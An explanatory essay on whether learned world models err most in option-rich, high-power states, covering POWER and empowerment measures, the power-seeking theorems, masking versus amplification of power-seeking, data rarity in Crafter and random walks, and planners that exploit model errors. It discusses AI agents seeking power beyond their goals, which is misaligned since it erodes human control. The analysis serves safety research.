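# Are option-rich, high-power states where learned world models are least accurate?

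## What is an option-rich state, and what can a learned model get wrong about it?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned predictor of the state that follows when an agent takes a given action in a given state. An agent can use the model to plan by predicting the results of several possible courses of action, comparing them and carrying out the best one. How well this works depends on the model's accuracy, and learned models contain errors.

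An option-rich state, or high-power state, is one from which the agent can bring about many different futures. For example, an agent at a locked door has more options if it holds the key. A well-known argument in AI safety is that agents with very different goals will tend to move toward option-rich states, because having many options is useful for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for most reward functions in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their proof covers agents that act optimally, which presupposes exact knowledge of the environment. An agent with a learned model doesn't have that knowledge. If its training data seldom contain option-rich states, its model may be least accurate in those states, and the errors could lead the agent toward power or away from it.

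### States, world models and planners

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states s and a set of actions a. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state and represents the goal. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on, and V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves.

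A real agent does not start with the function T. The simplest approach in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, is to fit an estimate of T to recorded trajectories, usually along with an estimate of R, and compute a policy from the two. This works only if the trajectories include actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes models that predict how the environment responds to an action from passive models, which use observations such as video to learn what usually happens next. A passive model blends together whatever the people or machines in the footage did, so it is little help in comparing two actions.

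The planner is the part of the agent that searches the model's predictions for the actions with the highest predicted return. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes background planning, where the model generates imagined experience to train a policy in advance, from decision-time planning, where the agent searches when it has to choose an action. Decision-time planning lets the agent take up a new goal without retraining, but the model's errors affect the search again at every step.

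### Two measures of options

Turner and colleagues measure a state by how well an optimal agent could do from it, averaged over many possible goals. They call the measure POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The expectation is over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so POWER has the same scale as a single reward.

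The second measure, empowerment, comes from information theory and requires no goals. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's choices and the state it later observes. Mutual information is the number of bits by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other, so empowerment is high when different choices lead to recognisably different results. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

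Authors differ on what counts as a choice. Salge and colleagues mostly use sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) uses skills, which are policies that can react along the way. It distinguishes a state's potential empowerment, achieved with the best possible set of skills, from its effective empowerment, achieved with a particular set. An agent in the dead end of a maze scores low on either, because its actions change almost nothing.

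A small example illustrates both measures. An agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a corridor with one door, and the right branch leads to a hall with eight. Each door opens into a separate room that the agent can never leave. Only these nine rooms give a reward. Each room's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the agent receives that amount at every step it spends in the room.

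In a state with m such doors, the best policy walks into the room with the highest reward and stays, which gives V*(s) − R(s) = (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) × (highest of m rewards). The series sums to γ/(1 − γ), which the factor in the definition cancels, so POWER is the expected highest of m draws. All m draws fall below x with probability xᵐ, so that expectation is the integral of 1 − xᵐ from 0 to 1, or m/(m + 1). The corridor (m = 1) has a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the hall (m = 8) has a POWER of 8/9 and an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The best of the nine rooms is on the right with probability 8/9, so an agent that knows the building and draws its goal at random turns right with the same probability.

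The two measures rank the states the same way but weigh options differently. Eight more doors in the hall would add one bit of empowerment but raise POWER only from 0.89 to 0.94, since the best of eight uniform draws is already close to the maximum. This small gain depends on the assumed goals. If each room instead had a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gave none, doubling the doors from eight to sixteen would nearly double POWER, from 0.077 to 0.149. Empowerment requires no assumption about goals but counts only the differences that the agent can sense. If four of the eight rooms look alike, the hall's empowerment falls to log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, while its POWER stays at 8/9.

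Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary horizon. They construct an environment in which a state's empowerment changes depending on whether the horizon is an even or odd number of steps. In another example, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one lets the agent choose an early reward and a late one independently and the other forces a trade-off between them. POWER is probably better for predicting what goal-directed agents do, because it is built from the same optimal values that such agents maximise. Empowerment has the practical advantage that researchers can estimate it from recorded transitions alone, as Garg and colleagues do.

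### Three errors that are easy to confuse

"The model is wrong about the hall" can mean that the model mispredicts the next state, that the agent misjudges the hall's value for its goal, or that the agent miscounts the options there. In the fork, each of these errors can occur without the other two.

A learned model can be wrong about the next state. If it swaps two doors, predicting room 4 behind door 3 and room 3 behind door 4, two of its eight predictions in the hall are false. It still predicts eight reachable rooms, so the computed POWER of 8/9 and empowerment of 3 bits are both correct. The predicted value of the hall is also correct for every goal, because the best of the eight rewards doesn't depend on the order of the doors. The agent therefore turns right exactly when it should. Once in the hall, it chooses the wrong door only for the two goals out of nine in which room 3 or room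 4 is best.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines TaxiGPT, a trained transformer that navigates between intersections. When the network gets its location wrong, it often confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, because their internal representations are similar. It can therefore be wrong about its state and still be right about its immediate options.

A model can misjudge a state's value for one goal even if it predicts every transition correctly. Suppose it predicts correctly where every door leads but gives room 5 a reward of 0.2 when the true reward is 0.9. An agent that would do best in room 5 will then undervalue the hall. The error changes neither the number of options nor POWER, which averages over a distribution of rewards and doesn't use the agent's own reward estimate.

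An agent can miscount its options even when every prediction it requests is accurate. Suppose the model correctly predicts what lies behind any door it is asked about, but the agent's list of available actions includes only four of the eight doors. The hall's estimated POWER is then 4/5 and its estimated empowerment is 2 bits, while its estimated value is unchanged for an agent whose favourite room is behind one of the four listed doors. The count can also be wrong when the model is perfect and the list is complete. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate a state's empowerment from the skills that an agent has learned to carry out there, and point out that imperfect skill learning yields only a lower bound. Salge and colleagues distinguish a state's actual empowerment from the agent's approximation of it, which is affected by the faults of the agent's world model.

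A model can predict states accurately and still miss changes in which actions are possible. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGWM*, studied events that cause such changes, such as crafting a pickaxe, which lets the agent mine stone. In Craftax, a survival game with four tiers of tools, they compared a standard world model with one that keeps an explicit graph of prerequisites. The standard model's prediction error was about 22 times lower, but it detected only 2.5% of the option-changing events, compared with 5.9% for random guessing and 98.6% for the graph model. The comparison somewhat favors the graph model, because its detector was trained on labels taken from the game, whereas the standard model's detector was a simple linear readout fitted to its frozen internal state. The standard model did reach 90.8% accuracy on the simpler task of predicting which capabilities hold at the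 next step. However, a predictor can score well by assuming that nothing changes, because option-changing events make up only 5–15% of steps across their environments.

Older work on sequence models also found that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly while representing the underlying state poorly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and a thousand rows and is played until the board is full. A model that always assigns each column a probability of 1/7 encodes nothing about the board, yet it proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states. The researchers also trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The model trained on shortest routes predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. But two routes that reach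 the same intersection with the same destination must allow the same continuations, and on a test of this the model scored 0.10 out of 1. When the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes dropped from 99% to 8%. A model trained on random walks handled the same detours almost perfectly, so the result depended heavily on the training data.

Prediction error itself also has parts that matter differently for options. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, restore a simulator to one fixed state, run K different action sequences from it, and compare the true outcomes z₁ … z_K with the predictions p₁ … p_K. The average squared error then splits exactly in two:

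average of ‖p_j − z_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖²

Here p̄ and z̄ are the averages over the K sequences. The first term measures error common to all actions, and the second measures error in how the actions differ. A model that gets the lighting wrong by the same amount in all eight rooms off the hall has a large first term but still predicts eight distinct outcomes. A model that predicts the average room behind every door has a first term of zero, but its predictions leave no options in the hall because every door leads to the same outcome.

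In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task that Min and colleagues examined, the common mistake made up most of the error. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences between actions improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the common mistake did, even though it left more total error. When they studied another model separately, correcting the common mistake worked better on two tasks.

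Training on squared error can also shrink the predicted differences between the outcomes of different actions. If these differences point partly in the wrong direction, with a cosine of c to the true ones, the error is lowest when their size is c times the true size. On a block-pushing task, Min and colleagues found that further training on squared error cut the predicted differences from 0.71 to 0.25 of their true size at the longest horizon tested. They did not estimate options, but this shrinkage would probably bias an option count downward, depending on the measure. In a noiseless deterministic world, two futures count as fully distinct however close they are, so Garg and colleagues add a fixed amount of noise to the actions before computing empowerment. With this noise, predicted outcomes that are closer together overlap more, which lowers the estimate.

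### Masking and amplification

The errors could make an agent seek too little power or too much. Under the masking hypothesis, they make the planner undervalue an option-rich state, so the agent passes up power that a better-informed agent would take. Under the amplification hypothesis, they instead make the planner overvalue the state, so the agent seeks power that its goal does not call for.

As an example of masking in the fork, suppose the model includes only one of the hall's eight doors. The hall's computed POWER is then 1/2, the same as the corridor's. Over randomly drawn goals, the agent turns right half the time instead of eight times in nine, and its average reward per step falls from 9/10, the expected reward of the best of nine rooms, to 2/3.

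Turner and colleagues describe a more extreme case in an appendix. A left-hand state leads to two outcomes, and ordinary exploration finds both. A right-hand state leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. With uniform rewards, the true POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. If one counts only the outcomes that a randomly exploring agent will ever find, the right-hand figure drops to 1/2 and the order reverses. The agent may visit the right-hand state constantly and still never try either of those two actions.

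Amplification can come from options that do not exist. If the model shows sixteen rooms behind the hall when there are only eight, the hall's POWER rises by about 0.05 under uniform rewards. If the model instead omits seven of the eight doors, POWER falls by 0.39. So with undemanding goals, miscounting options hides power more easily than it exaggerates it. With the picky goals described earlier, the imaginary rooms nearly double the hall's POWER, and the asymmetry disappears.

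Overrated outcomes are probably the more important route. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model overrates. One overrated room is enough to attract the planner, and the hall leads to eight rooms the model could overrate, while the corridor leads to only one. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high even when no single estimate is biased upward, an effect called maximization bias.

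An error in either direction matters only if it changes the state's value for the agent's actual goal. An ordinary planner has one reward function and never computes POWER, so a door missing from its model matters only if that door leads toward its goal. Agents that pursue empowerment for its own sake, like those of Ji and colleagues, are an exception, because miscounting options gives them the wrong reward.

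### From rare data to a different action

A shortage of data about option-rich states changes what an agent does only if several conditions hold. First, the shortage has to exist, either in visits to those states or in trials of the actions available there. Even if the records contain equally many visits to the hall and the corridor, each door in the hall gets only an eighth as many trials on average. Second, the shortage has to make the model less accurate, which it may not do if the model generalises well from seven doors to the eighth.

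The inaccuracy also has to affect something that planning depends on, and average prediction error is a poor guide to whether it does. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of one world model on a navigation task. Their one-step errors, relative to a forecast that nothing moves, were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, and their planning success rates at the longer of two step budgets were 80%, 14% and 26%. The least accurate version planned best. The versions also differed in how much history they received, so prediction error may not explain the ranking, but choosing the version with the lowest error would still have given 26% success instead of 80%.

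An error that reaches the predicted values changes the agent's choice only if it is in the right direction and large enough to reorder the alternatives. If the corridor's room is worth 0.5 and the best room off the hall is worth 0.9, the model can underrate the hall by 0.3 and the agent still turns right. If the corridor's room is worth 0.85, underrating the hall by 0.06 sends the agent left. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses such reversals to define model exploitation. Under its definition, two transition models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders for the same task.

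Finally, the search has to find the plan that the model overrates. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tests for this by executing a planner's current plan after every round of its search. Sometimes an intermediate plan solves the problem, but further search replaces it with a final plan that fails. On two benchmark tasks, the two plans could be compared in 82 such problems, and the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan in all 82.

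## Are option-rich states rare in the data that world models learn from?

Some option-rich states are hard to reach. For example, getting a tool or a stock of materials gives an agent new options, but it usually takes a long series of correct actions, which an agent acting at random seldom completes. Others, such as a landing that connects all the rooms on a floor, are hard to avoid. How often either kind appears in a model's training data also depends on who or what collected the data.

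### Advantages at the end of long sequences

Suppose an advantage takes ten steps to acquire, each step succeeds half the time, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. Then one attempt in 1,024 (2¹⁰) succeeds. Researchers use environments like this to test how well agents explore. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes "deep sea", an N × N grid in which an agent that moves left and right at random reaches the rewarding state with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action leads to the next state and the other ends the attempt. An agent that doesn't adjust its exploration to what it finds needs on the order of 2ᴴ attempts to make progress on a chain of H steps.

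The odds of reaching such a state depend heavily on the success rate of each step. If each step succeeds 90% of the time instead of 50%, about 35% of attempts complete all ten steps. The same state can therefore be very rare in a beginner's data and common in an expert's.

The survival game Crafter, introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), is a less artificial example. The player gathers resources and builds tools, many of which give access to further resources. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, which requires a wooden pickaxe. Crafter has 17 actions, ten of which place or make something and have no effect without the right materials. A player with an empty inventory therefore has at most seven working actions, while a well-stocked player beside a table and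 a furnace can have all 17.

An agent that chose its actions at random for a million steps collected wood in 24.4% of episodes, placed a table in 4.4% and made a wooden pickaxe in 0.3%. So about one in six episodes with wood led to a table, and about one in fifteen with a table led to a pickaxe. The success rate for everything that depends on the pickaxe rounded to 0.0%.

In a million steps, such an agent chooses "make iron pickaxe" about 59,000 times, and almost every time nothing happens. A world model trained on these records has plenty of data about the action but almost none about the states in which the action works. A count of actions would not show this imbalance.

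### Junctions and starting points

The opposite argument comes from the theory of random walks. On an undirected graph, where the agent can cross every connection in both directions, a random walk visits each state in proportion to its number of connections. *Random Walks on Graphs* (Lovász, 1993) gives a state's long-run share of visits as d/2m, where d is its number of connections and m is the number of connections in the whole graph. If a hub has eight leaves, each connected only to the hub, then m is 8, so the hub receives 8/16 of all visits and each leaf receives 1/16.

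Empowerment also tends to be high at junctions. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) computed it for small gridworlds, including one where a narrow opening joins two rooms. With a discount factor of 0.5, the most empowered states were the opening and the centres of the rooms. With a factor of 0.95, which gives more weight to distant outcomes, empowerment was highest around the opening. Garg and colleagues' empowerment maps, estimated from recorded data, also peak at the junctions of a maze. In the two-room gridworld, any trajectory that covers both rooms must pass through the opening.

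Where choices are irreversible, the starting state leads to the most places. In the fork example, the agent can reach nine rooms from the fork, eight from the hall and one from the corridor. A random agent passes the fork in every episode and the hall in half of them. In any deterministic environment, the starting state leads everywhere that later states lead. Even in the combination lock, the first state leads to every other state and appears in every attempt.

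A later state can still have more options within a limited time. The fork is one step further from the rooms than the hall is, so its POWER is 0.9γ, compared with 8/9 for the hall. The hall has more POWER unless the agent is patient enough that γ is above about 0.988. Similarly, a Crafter player with a pickaxe can do more in the next hundred steps than one who has yet to find a tree.

But a model trained on good coverage of the starting state can predict exactly what each action does there and still predict poorly where the agent could eventually get to. The fork is valuable because of the nine rooms behind it, and a random agent enters each of the hall's eight rooms in only one episode out of 16. In the lock, the first state appears in every attempt, while the last state of a ten-step chain appears in one attempt out of 1,024.

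### Setbacks matter more than distance

A state isn't rare just because reaching it takes a long sequence of moves. Lovász shows that a random walker who starts at one end of a path needs k² steps on average to reach the point k steps away. For ten steps that is 100, compared with 1,024 attempts for the lock, because a wrong move sets the walker back only one step instead of erasing all progress. On any undirected graph with n states, the expected time from one state to another is at most about (4/27)n³ steps, or about 3,900 for 30 states. Lovász notes that such polynomial limits don't hold for directed graphs, where the agent can't always undo a move.

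An advantage that the agent can't easily lose may even dominate the data. In another gridworld in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues placed a key at the top of a hallway. The agent can pick it up or put it down there, and needs it to enter other parts of the grid. The most empowered state is the centre of the room with the key in hand. Suppose the hallway has 10 cells and the room has 25, so there are 10 states without the key and 35 with it. If every move has an equally likely opposite, a random agent spends equal time in each state in the long run, so it has the key 78% of the time. Short episodes that always begin without the key would reduce that share considerably.

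One-way moves can reverse this. *Extreme values of the stationary distribution of random walks on directed graphs* (Aksoy, Chung and Peng, 2016) calculates how unevenly a random walk can visit states when the agent can get from any state to any other. On an undirected graph with n states, the most-visited state gets at most n times as many visits as the least-visited one. On a directed graph, the ratio can reach about (2/3)(n − 1)!. With ten states, the paper's exact formula gives a ratio of 272,742.

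One of the graphs that reach this maximum works like a ladder. From each rung below the top, the agent either climbs one rung or drops to any lower rung, with every possible move equally likely. From the top it drops to the bottom. With five rungs, the long-run shares of visits, from bottom to top, are 17/56, 22/56, 12/56, 4/56 and 1/56. The fourth rung has four possible moves, more than any other, but receives only 7% of the visits. The second rung has two moves and receives 39%. The top rung is visited least and has only one move. States with more options therefore aren't always rarer, even in an example that favors the claim that option-rich states are rare.

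In Crafter, a player builds up an inventory over many steps but loses all of it on dying, and the next episode starts in a new world. Many real advantages, such as savings or access rights, are probably similar, since they usually take longer to build up than to lose. Junctions are therefore common in data from agents that move around freely, but acquired advantages are rare when they take many steps to build and a mistake can wipe them out.

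Common junctions also differ less in POWER from their surroundings than you might expect from their number of exits. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the POWER of the hub and its leaves differs by at most 0.01, although the hub has a one-step empowerment of 3 bits and each leaf has none. Over ten reversible steps, the bound allows a difference of up to 0.10. The bound doesn't apply when the agent can't go back, as with the hall and the corridor, whose POWER differs by 0.39. The largest differences in POWER can therefore be between states that are far apart or on different sides of an irreversible choice.

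### Dividing the data among the options

Counting visits also overstates how much the data reveal about a state with many exits, because each visit tests only one of them.

A random walker is in a state with d connections for d/2m of its steps, and chooses any particular exit with probability 1/d. The share of all steps that use this exit is therefore

d/2m × 1/d = 1/2m

A state with more connections gets proportionally more visits but divides them among more exits, so the walker uses every connection equally often in each direction. In the hub example, each move between the hub and a particular leaf, in either direction, makes up 1/16 of the data. In 1,600 steps, the walker is at the hub about 800 times and at each leaf about 100 times, so it tries each of the hub's eight exits about 100 times, as often as it tries a leaf's only exit. A model that learns each transition separately will therefore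 predict the hub's transitions no better than a leaf's, even though the hub gets eight times as many visits.

The model also has more predictions to get right at the hub, which has eight exits, than at a leaf, which has one. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the model gets a leaf's only prediction wrong 1% of the time, but gets at least one of the hub's eight wrong 7.7% of the time. Even if one trial is enough to learn a transition perfectly, a random walker needs about 22 visits to the hub, on average, to try all eight exits. This is an example of the coupon collector problem.

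On the ladder, each move from the fourth rung makes up only 1/56 of the data, or under 2%, because the walker seldom gets there and then has four moves to choose from. The bottom rung's only move makes up 30%.

Neural networks can generalise from one exit to another, which could improve predictions at the hub more than at the leaves. The calculation is therefore most relevant to options that have little in common, such as the different uses of a large sum of money.

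The calculation also assumes that the walker chooses its exits at random. An agent that always goes to the same leaf still spends half its time at the hub but collects no data on seven of the eight exits. The hub would look very well covered if one counted only state visits.

### The same state in different collectors' data

Hafner's results for Crafter show that how often a dataset includes particular achievements depends greatly on which agent collects it. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent reached a given achievement at least once. Plan2Explore receives no reward from the game and looks for situations from which its world model could learn the most. PPO and DreamerV2 learn from the game's reward, and DreamerV2 also uses a world model to train its policy.

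| Achievement | Random | Plan2Explore | PPO | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 46.8% | 83.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 16.3% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 3.3% | 21.1% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |
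| Place plant | 44.6% | 14.0% | 65.0% | 84.4% | 24% |

The percentages for the artificial agents cover every episode from a million steps of training, so DreamerV2's percentages describe the data its world model learned from. Only about one episode in 500 included a stone pickaxe. The human figures come from 100 games played by five people who had read the instructions and practised for several hours.

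How rare these states are depends as much on how long an agent trains as on what type of agent it is. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, it occasionally made iron tools. *Craftax* (2024) reports a run of a billion steps on Craftax-Classic, a faster version of the same game. By the end, a reward-trained PPO agent with memory reliably reached every achievement except collecting diamonds, which it did somewhat reliably, and eating plants, which it did very rarely. An iron pickaxe can therefore be absent from one agent's data and routine in another's, even under the same game rules.

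Researchers can also train an expert specifically to produce data. *CrafterDojo* (2025) presents a trained policy that outperforms a human expert on all 22 achievements, so researchers can easily record many advanced games. In the same project, an agent trained to imitate recorded play scored much higher as the dataset grew to about 10,000 to 12,000 episodes, but improved little when it grew to 18,000.

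Expert data also have gaps. The human experts placed a plant in 24% of their games, while the random agent did so in 45% of its episodes. Skilled players skip many of the things a game allows, and they make few of the mistakes from which a model could learn what goes wrong. Benchmarks for learning from recorded data therefore often provide several datasets for one environment. The datasets Garg and colleagues used range from long, goal-directed trajectories to very noisy actions and movement close to a random walk.

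### Agents that look for options

An agent that seeks out option-rich states will collect data about them itself. Ji and colleagues built such an agent in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. Their method, SEE, uses two policies in each episode. The first moves the agent toward states with high estimated empowerment, and the second then carries out a randomly chosen skill. A classifier predicts from the outcome which skill the agent used. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the estimated empowerment of the state where the policies switched. The first policy receives this estimate as its reward.

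The researchers tested SEE in four settings. A simulated ant robot in a closed arena learned to walk to the centre, away from the walls. When they measured empowerment only by control over a ball, the robot went to the ball instead, and its skills kicked the ball in different directions. A robot gripper learned to stay near three blocks and knock them about.

The fourth setting was Crafter, in which each episode began with 100 steps of the first policy. After a billion steps of training, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode without any reward from the game. The best earlier method that relied on an agent's own motivation to explore had reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training it also learned to build shelters out of plants and tables when enemies appeared,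 and it learned to avoid or kill them.

The researchers' choices explain some of this behaviour. They defined empowerment in Crafter as control over the inventory, which directly favours collecting and crafting. They left out health and hunger, among other quantities, because an agent can gain control over its health by learning to harm itself. A variant of SEE reached more than nine achievements even though its reward was no longer a valid estimate of empowerment, so the number of achievements is an imperfect measure of how strongly the agent seeks options. The reward-trained agent in *Craftax* did far better after the same number of steps, but it was rewarded for a list of achievements that includes each of the important tools.

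In one experiment, the researchers removed SEE's switch, so the agent practised its skills only from the episode's starting state. It still learned useful skills there, but it no longer reliably found the centre of the arena or the blocks, and it unlocked few achievements in Crafter. This was probably because it could no longer judge how much control it would have in states where it had never practised.

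Ji and colleagues also argue that LatentGCE, an earlier method that estimates empowerment with a learned forward model of the environment, needs data covering many sequences of actions in high-empowerment regions. Such data are harder to collect in environments with more dimensions. The number of sequences also grows very quickly with their length. With eight choices at each step, there are 512 sequences of three steps, and the researchers ran LatentGCE with sequences of 100 steps. In the ant arena, the LatentGCE agent hardly moved, so it had little chance of collecting the data it needed. However, the researchers had to rebuild parts of the method from its published description, so a better implementation might perform better. A world model that predicts one step at a time needs less data, because it can combine transitions that it learned separately.

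SEE's results show that an agent can be drawn to option-rich states and practise there. SEE does not learn a world model, but a model trained on the agent's experience would probably cover these states better than one trained on random play. However, the agent first has to come across these states and recognise that they offer more control.

A model trained on a fixed dataset can't fill its gaps this way. Garg and colleagues make the same distinction for methods that estimate empowerment: an agent that keeps acting corrects its model's errors with new data, while a method restricted to old data keeps them. If whoever collected the data never held an iron pickaxe, more training on that data won't supply the missing transitions.

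Some positions can't be sampled in advance. The first agent to control a company's entire budget, for example, has at best the records of agents that controlled parts of it, and it can spend the money only once. In a simulator, an agent can make many trials from a single option-rich state. In Crafter, SEE did this by copying the game at the moment of the switch and trying new skills from the copies, which added about 0.9 simulated steps for every step of ordinary play.

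## Are learned models measurably worse where the agent has more options?

A learned model's errors should typically be larger where data are scarce. Suppose every door in the fork example sticks half the time, and the model estimates each door's chance of opening from recorded attempts. With n attempts, the typical error of the estimate is √(0.25/n). If the agent visits the corridor and the hall 800 times each and tries one door per visit, the corridor's only door gets 800 attempts, while each of the hall's eight doors gets 100 if the agent tries them equally often. The typical error is then about 1.8 percentage points for the corridor's door and 5 points for each hall door, which is √8, or about 2.8, times as large.

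This calculation treats every door as a separate problem. A neural network uses the same weights for all doors, so its error can be lower or higher than the square-root rule predicts. The network may predict an untried door well because similar doors behave the same way. It may also get an unusual door wrong, even after many attempts, because it treats that door like the more common ones.

No published study appears to have measured how a world model's error varies with the number of options available in a state. The closest experiments measured how well models predict the results of unfamiliar actions, which states give robots the most control, and which kinds of error spoil a plan.

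### Learning an action's effect somewhere else

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested how far a model can generalise from one part of an environment to another. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learns a world model of the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Most play takes place in a region called the Overworld, while two others, the Nether and the End, have different landscapes and materials. The researchers trained a model on video from all three regions but included the players' key presses and mouse movements only for the Overworld. They then tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the other two.

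On two standard measures of image similarity, the model closed 76% and 80% of the gap between a model trained with no recorded actions and one trained with all of them. In a separate test across the whole dataset, training with 100 hours of recorded actions, about 4% of the total, closed 85% and 100% of the gap. The square-root rule would predict this model's errors poorly.

The model did need training video of the places themselves. When the researchers left out all video of the Nether, it generated poor video from Nether starting images. Walking, looking around and digging also work in much the same way in every region, so an option with no counterpart elsewhere, such as a tool with a unique use, would probably benefit less from this kind of generalisation.

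### Unfamiliar actions

An older study, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), shows the opposite tendency. MuZero is a game-playing agent whose model predicts future rewards, values and the agent's own preferred moves, instead of the next image. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Starting from states the agents reached during play, they compared the model's predicted total reward with the true total for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two games.

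The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger its model's error tended to be. This was true in all three games and at every stage of training examined. The researchers also used models saved at different times to evaluate the same agent's policies from other times. Each model was most accurate for the policy the agent was following when the model was saved. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that the policy is better.

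MuZero partly avoids the problem through the way it searches. It repeatedly picks an action to simulate by choosing the one with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the action's estimated value, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. P(a) is the policy prior, the probability that a separately trained part of the network assigns to the action, and c scales the second term. If two actions have been tried equally often, one with a prior of 1% gets a tenth of the bonus that one with a prior of 10% gets. The search therefore spends most of its time on actions the agent already tends to take.

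He and colleagues replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions. They also used random play instead of MuZero's value network to estimate the value at the end of each simulated sequence, so that the results would depend on the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, planning with the learned model then failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the game's true rules. In Cart Pole, they found that the prior also led the search to sequences that the model predicted more accurately.

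These results concern unusual actions and offer little evidence about the number of options. In Cart Pole, for example, the player can push left or right in every state. The games are also small, and He and colleagues caution that models with other training objectives may behave differently. But the findings suggest a problem with newly acquired options. An agent that has just gained access to a workshop has seldom used its tools, so almost any plan that uses them is unfamiliar.

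### Changing only the coverage

A weakness of the MuZero comparison is that the sequences an agent avoids may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as ending in crashes. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, dealt with this by deliberately varying the coverage of the training data. They trained video-generating world models to choose a single action, such as a kick or a push, by predicting the outcome of each candidate. The agent that collected the training data departed from its default action in 25%, 5% or 0.5% of the recordings, while the tasks, the available actions and the type of model stayed the same.

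The researchers measured regret, the value lost by not choosing the best available action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random action averages 1. Across four tasks, the standard model's average regret rose from 0.126 when 25% of recordings departed from the default to 0.257 at 5% and 0.693 at 0.5%. This is good evidence that scarce data about an action can cause bad decisions. But it doesn't show how the model's error varies between states, or whether states with more options are affected more.

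Scoring more candidate actions did not make up for missing data. On a simulated block-pushing task with 5% coverage, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 reduced the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30, but with 0.5% coverage, regret stayed at about 0.75. Adding 300 recordings of the under-represented actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 from the original collector, which mostly repeated its default action, cut it only to 0.38.

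The one exception was a task where a simulated arm reached for a point without touching anything. Recordings of the missing actions did not help there, though they did when the same arm had to push a block. A network can fill the gaps between recorded reaching movements because a small change in the movement makes only a small difference to where the arm ends up. With pushing, a small change can decide whether the arm hits the block at all.

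Kim and colleagues also use a formula from their earlier work that connects coverage with regret. For a planner that always takes the action with the highest predicted value, it reduces to

regret ≤ ε × ‖α* − α‖

Here ε is the model's root-mean-square error on the training data, excluding any error that is the same for all actions. For each action, α* is how often the best policy takes it divided by how often it appears in the data, and α is the same ratio for the planner. The double bars denote the root-mean-square difference over the training data.

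Suppose the data for the hall include all eight doors equally often and the planner picks the wrong one. The ratio is 8 for the best door under the best policy and 8 for the chosen door under the planner. The average squared difference is (64 + 64)/8 = 16, so regret can be as high as 4ε. With only two doors, the limit is 2ε. The same average error can therefore cause more regret where there are more options, although regret reaches the limit only if all of the error falls on the best door and the chosen one.

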